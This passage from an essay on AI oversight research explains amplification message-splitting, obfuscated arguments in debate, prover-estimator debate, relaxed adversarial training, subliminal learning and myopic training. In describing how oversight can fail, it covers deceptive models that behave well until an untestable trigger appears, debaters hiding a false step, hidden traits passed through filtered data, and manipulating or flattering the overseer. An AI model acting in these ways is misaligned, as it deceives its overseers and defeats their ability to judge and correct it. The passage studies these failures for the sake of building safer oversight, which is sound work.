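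Each piece has to be simpler than the whole message, so it must leave out a good deal. In Christiano's rough calculation, if H splits a message into 16 pieces, someone who sees one piece should have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the whole message.

People could also test how complex the simplest attack is. Ten people who each made up a message every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and deliberately looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random messages wouldn't contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but he felt unsafe assuming the same about 10³⁰. On his scale, pieces with a complexity of up to about 27 are therefore probably safe, while 100 is too high.

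Splitting up messages in this way makes the group less capable. A translator who isn't allowed to see a whole French sentence will translate it badly, and after enough splitting the group may know no French and have to consult a dictionary. Christiano would accept this loss if a large enough group could still learn what it needed from outside sources, but he left open whether it could. He has since said that this kind of splitting can't work on its own.

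### A long argument with one false step

Splitting an argument into pieces doesn't help if every piece looks harmless. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found and countered several dishonest tactics. For example, debaters could change what they meant by an ambiguous statement, so the rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater who had made it. But they found no answer to *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a mistake that neither side can locate.

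Suppose a bridge has 1,024 parts and can carry trams only if every part is strong enough. One part is too weak. Both debaters know the bridge will fail, because they have learned from thousands of other bridges to recognize one that will, but neither knows which part is to blame. The dishonest debater says that the northern and southern halves are both strong enough, so the bridge is safe. The honest debater has to dispute one half and can only guess which. To reach the weak part, it would have to guess correctly at each of ten successive halvings, and the probability of doing so is 1 in 1,024.

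The judge can't rely on spot checks to tell whether the bridge has a weak part. Testing 20 parts at random finds the weak one only 2% of the time. If the judge initially thought there was a 50% chance of a weak part, finding nothing wrong in 20 parts should lower that estimate only to 49.5%. A debate about a sound bridge would look almost the same, because a dishonest opponent would insist that some part must be weak but say it can't identify which one.

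If a failing bridge always had at least 100 weak parts, 20 checks would find one about 87% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if it would similarly contain many flaws whenever it was wrong, or if it is short enough to search. They believe many important decisions have no such argument.

Barnes and Christiano also give a purely mathematical example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, although quick tests show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can pick a smaller number and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below the chosen number and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also find the factors by repeatedly halving the range to search. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn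 that factoring is hard. They were more worried that people could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

The debater looks for a claim that would support the wrong answer and has about a 50% chance of being true, then assumes it and looks for another. After ten such claims, the chance that all of them are true is only about 1 in 1,000. The debater therefore almost always has at least one false claim to build on, without knowing which.

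Barnes and Christiano think this may seriously limit amplification too. Suppose H asks a separate copy of X about each part of the weak bridge. Every copy honestly replies that its part has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being strong enough. If H multiplies these probabilities, the bridge appears to have a 37% chance of being safe. But if H had asked about the whole bridge, X would have put that chance at 0. Splitting the question has lost something X knew, even though each copy's estimate was reasonable.

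### Making the other side find the mistake

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by having the debaters write out the whole argument. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI may become impossibly long when written in steps a person can follow.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) instead change who has to find the mistake. A *prover* splits its claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and if neither player can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

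In the weak bridge example, the prover claims that both halves are strong enough. The estimator knows that one half is weak but not which, so it gives each a 50% chance of being strong enough. The prover has to dispute one of these estimates, but it doesn't know which half is weak either, so on average it gains nothing. This shared ignorance helps the honest side, whereas under the old rules it helped the dishonest side.

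Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a prover defending a false claim, without needing much more computation than the prover. True claims are harder to establish. Even if the bridge is sound, the estimator can give each of its 1,024 parts a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being strong enough, and the prover can hardly show that such a tiny doubt is mistaken. Yet these doubts can add up to a large doubt about the whole bridge, because they are consistent with one part always being weak.

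The protocol therefore guarantees success only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. For the bridge, the prover might propose three load tests, any one of which would show that the bridge is strong. If the estimator lowers the chance of passing each test from 99% to 90%, the bridge still has at least a 90% chance of passing one of them. The prover needs to find only one stable argument, and training should encourage it to look for one.

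The protocol rejects a true claim if every practical argument for it is unstable. This is a sensible way to fail when deciding whether to open a new bridge. It is less helpful when deciding whether to close a bridge that trams already use, because the rejection shows only that the prover had no stable argument.

In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem that came from how they defined stability. The result is also limited to ideal players. The proof constructs the estimator after the prover has settled on a strategy, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but not that two models learning at the same time will produce one.

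### What a student can learn besides the answers

Even if the amplified system is safe, its student may not be, because a deceptive model can match every training answer. It might behave well until a prompt contains something its testers couldn't have produced, such as the factors of RSA-2048, so ordinary testing would never reveal the deception.

Besides having the amplified system inspect X during training, Hubinger has proposed *relaxed adversarial training*. In ordinary adversarial training, an opponent looks for an input that makes the model misbehave, and the model then trains on that input. In the relaxed version, the opponent only has to describe a kind of situation, such as "the prompt contains the factors". The overseer uses tools that reveal X's internal workings to estimate

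penalty = P(the situation arises) × P(X behaves unacceptably if it does),

and training pushes the penalty down. The overseer might find the part of X that would recognise the factors and activate it directly, without ever having them.

Like training on inspection results, this may teach X to look harmless to the tools if the estimates are inaccurate. ARC, an organisation Christiano founded, is trying to analyse a model's learned algorithm, instead of running it on examples, to estimate how often the model will do something rare but unacceptable. ARC still needs a way to handle realistic inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT.

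A student model can also pick up traits that no reader could find in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except plain numbers and trained another copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model answered "owl" about 12% of the time and the new copy about 60%. Number lists from a model with harmful tendencies also led student models to give some harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

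The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, one small training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting point towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

This is worrying for repeated distillation, because the teacher contains copies of the previous model and the student would normally start from the same base model. H could read every training answer, find nothing wrong, and still pass on a hidden trait. Good traits, including corrigibility, could spread in the same way, so the effect favours whatever traits the early models have. In the experiment the teacher wrote all the data, but in amplification H or H' writes the final answers, so the effect may be weaker. Using a different base model each round would probably weaken it further, but would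 be expensive.

### What a myopic component would change

Myopic training helps most against manipulation that takes several steps, such as exaggerating the tram's cost in one summary so that H is more likely to approve a recommendation of buses in the next.

A model with truly myopic goals would also have little reason to resist correction. Because it would care only about its current answer, it would gain nothing by stopping its developers from changing it tomorrow, or by behaving well now so that it can misbehave later. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that goals which extend at most one step ahead are often corrigible but reduce performance, and that MONA makes up for only part of the loss. As discussed earlier, though, myopic training may not produce a model with truly myopic goals.

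But Christiano's ravine requires more than a lack of resistance. It works because a corrigible model tries to improve the next model, which a myopic model has no incentive to do. H would have to reward that kind of help within the current answer, for instance by giving a high rating when X volunteers a reason to doubt its own forecast.

Myopia does not prevent several of the other failures. A copy can fall for an attack, or pass on a hidden trait, without optimizing for anything beyond its current answer. H can combine two innocent questions into a harmful search even if every copy is myopic. When H keeps only the plans that please, flattery earns immediate rewards, so myopic training reinforces it.

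A myopic model can also mislead H in a single answer. Hubinger suspected that a myopic participant in his market-making proposal wouldn't scheme for the future but would still exploit weaknesses in the human's judgement. He considered this less dangerous than long-term deception but "still a pretty serious problem". Training by imitation would remove the direct reward for persuasion that exists when training on approval.

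A single step can be long enough to produce one report containing all 1,024 claims about the bridge. If H can't find the false claim, H may give the report a high rating. With smaller steps, H would have to combine the separate answers, and as in the bridge example, each answer can seem reasonable even when the bridge is certain to fail.
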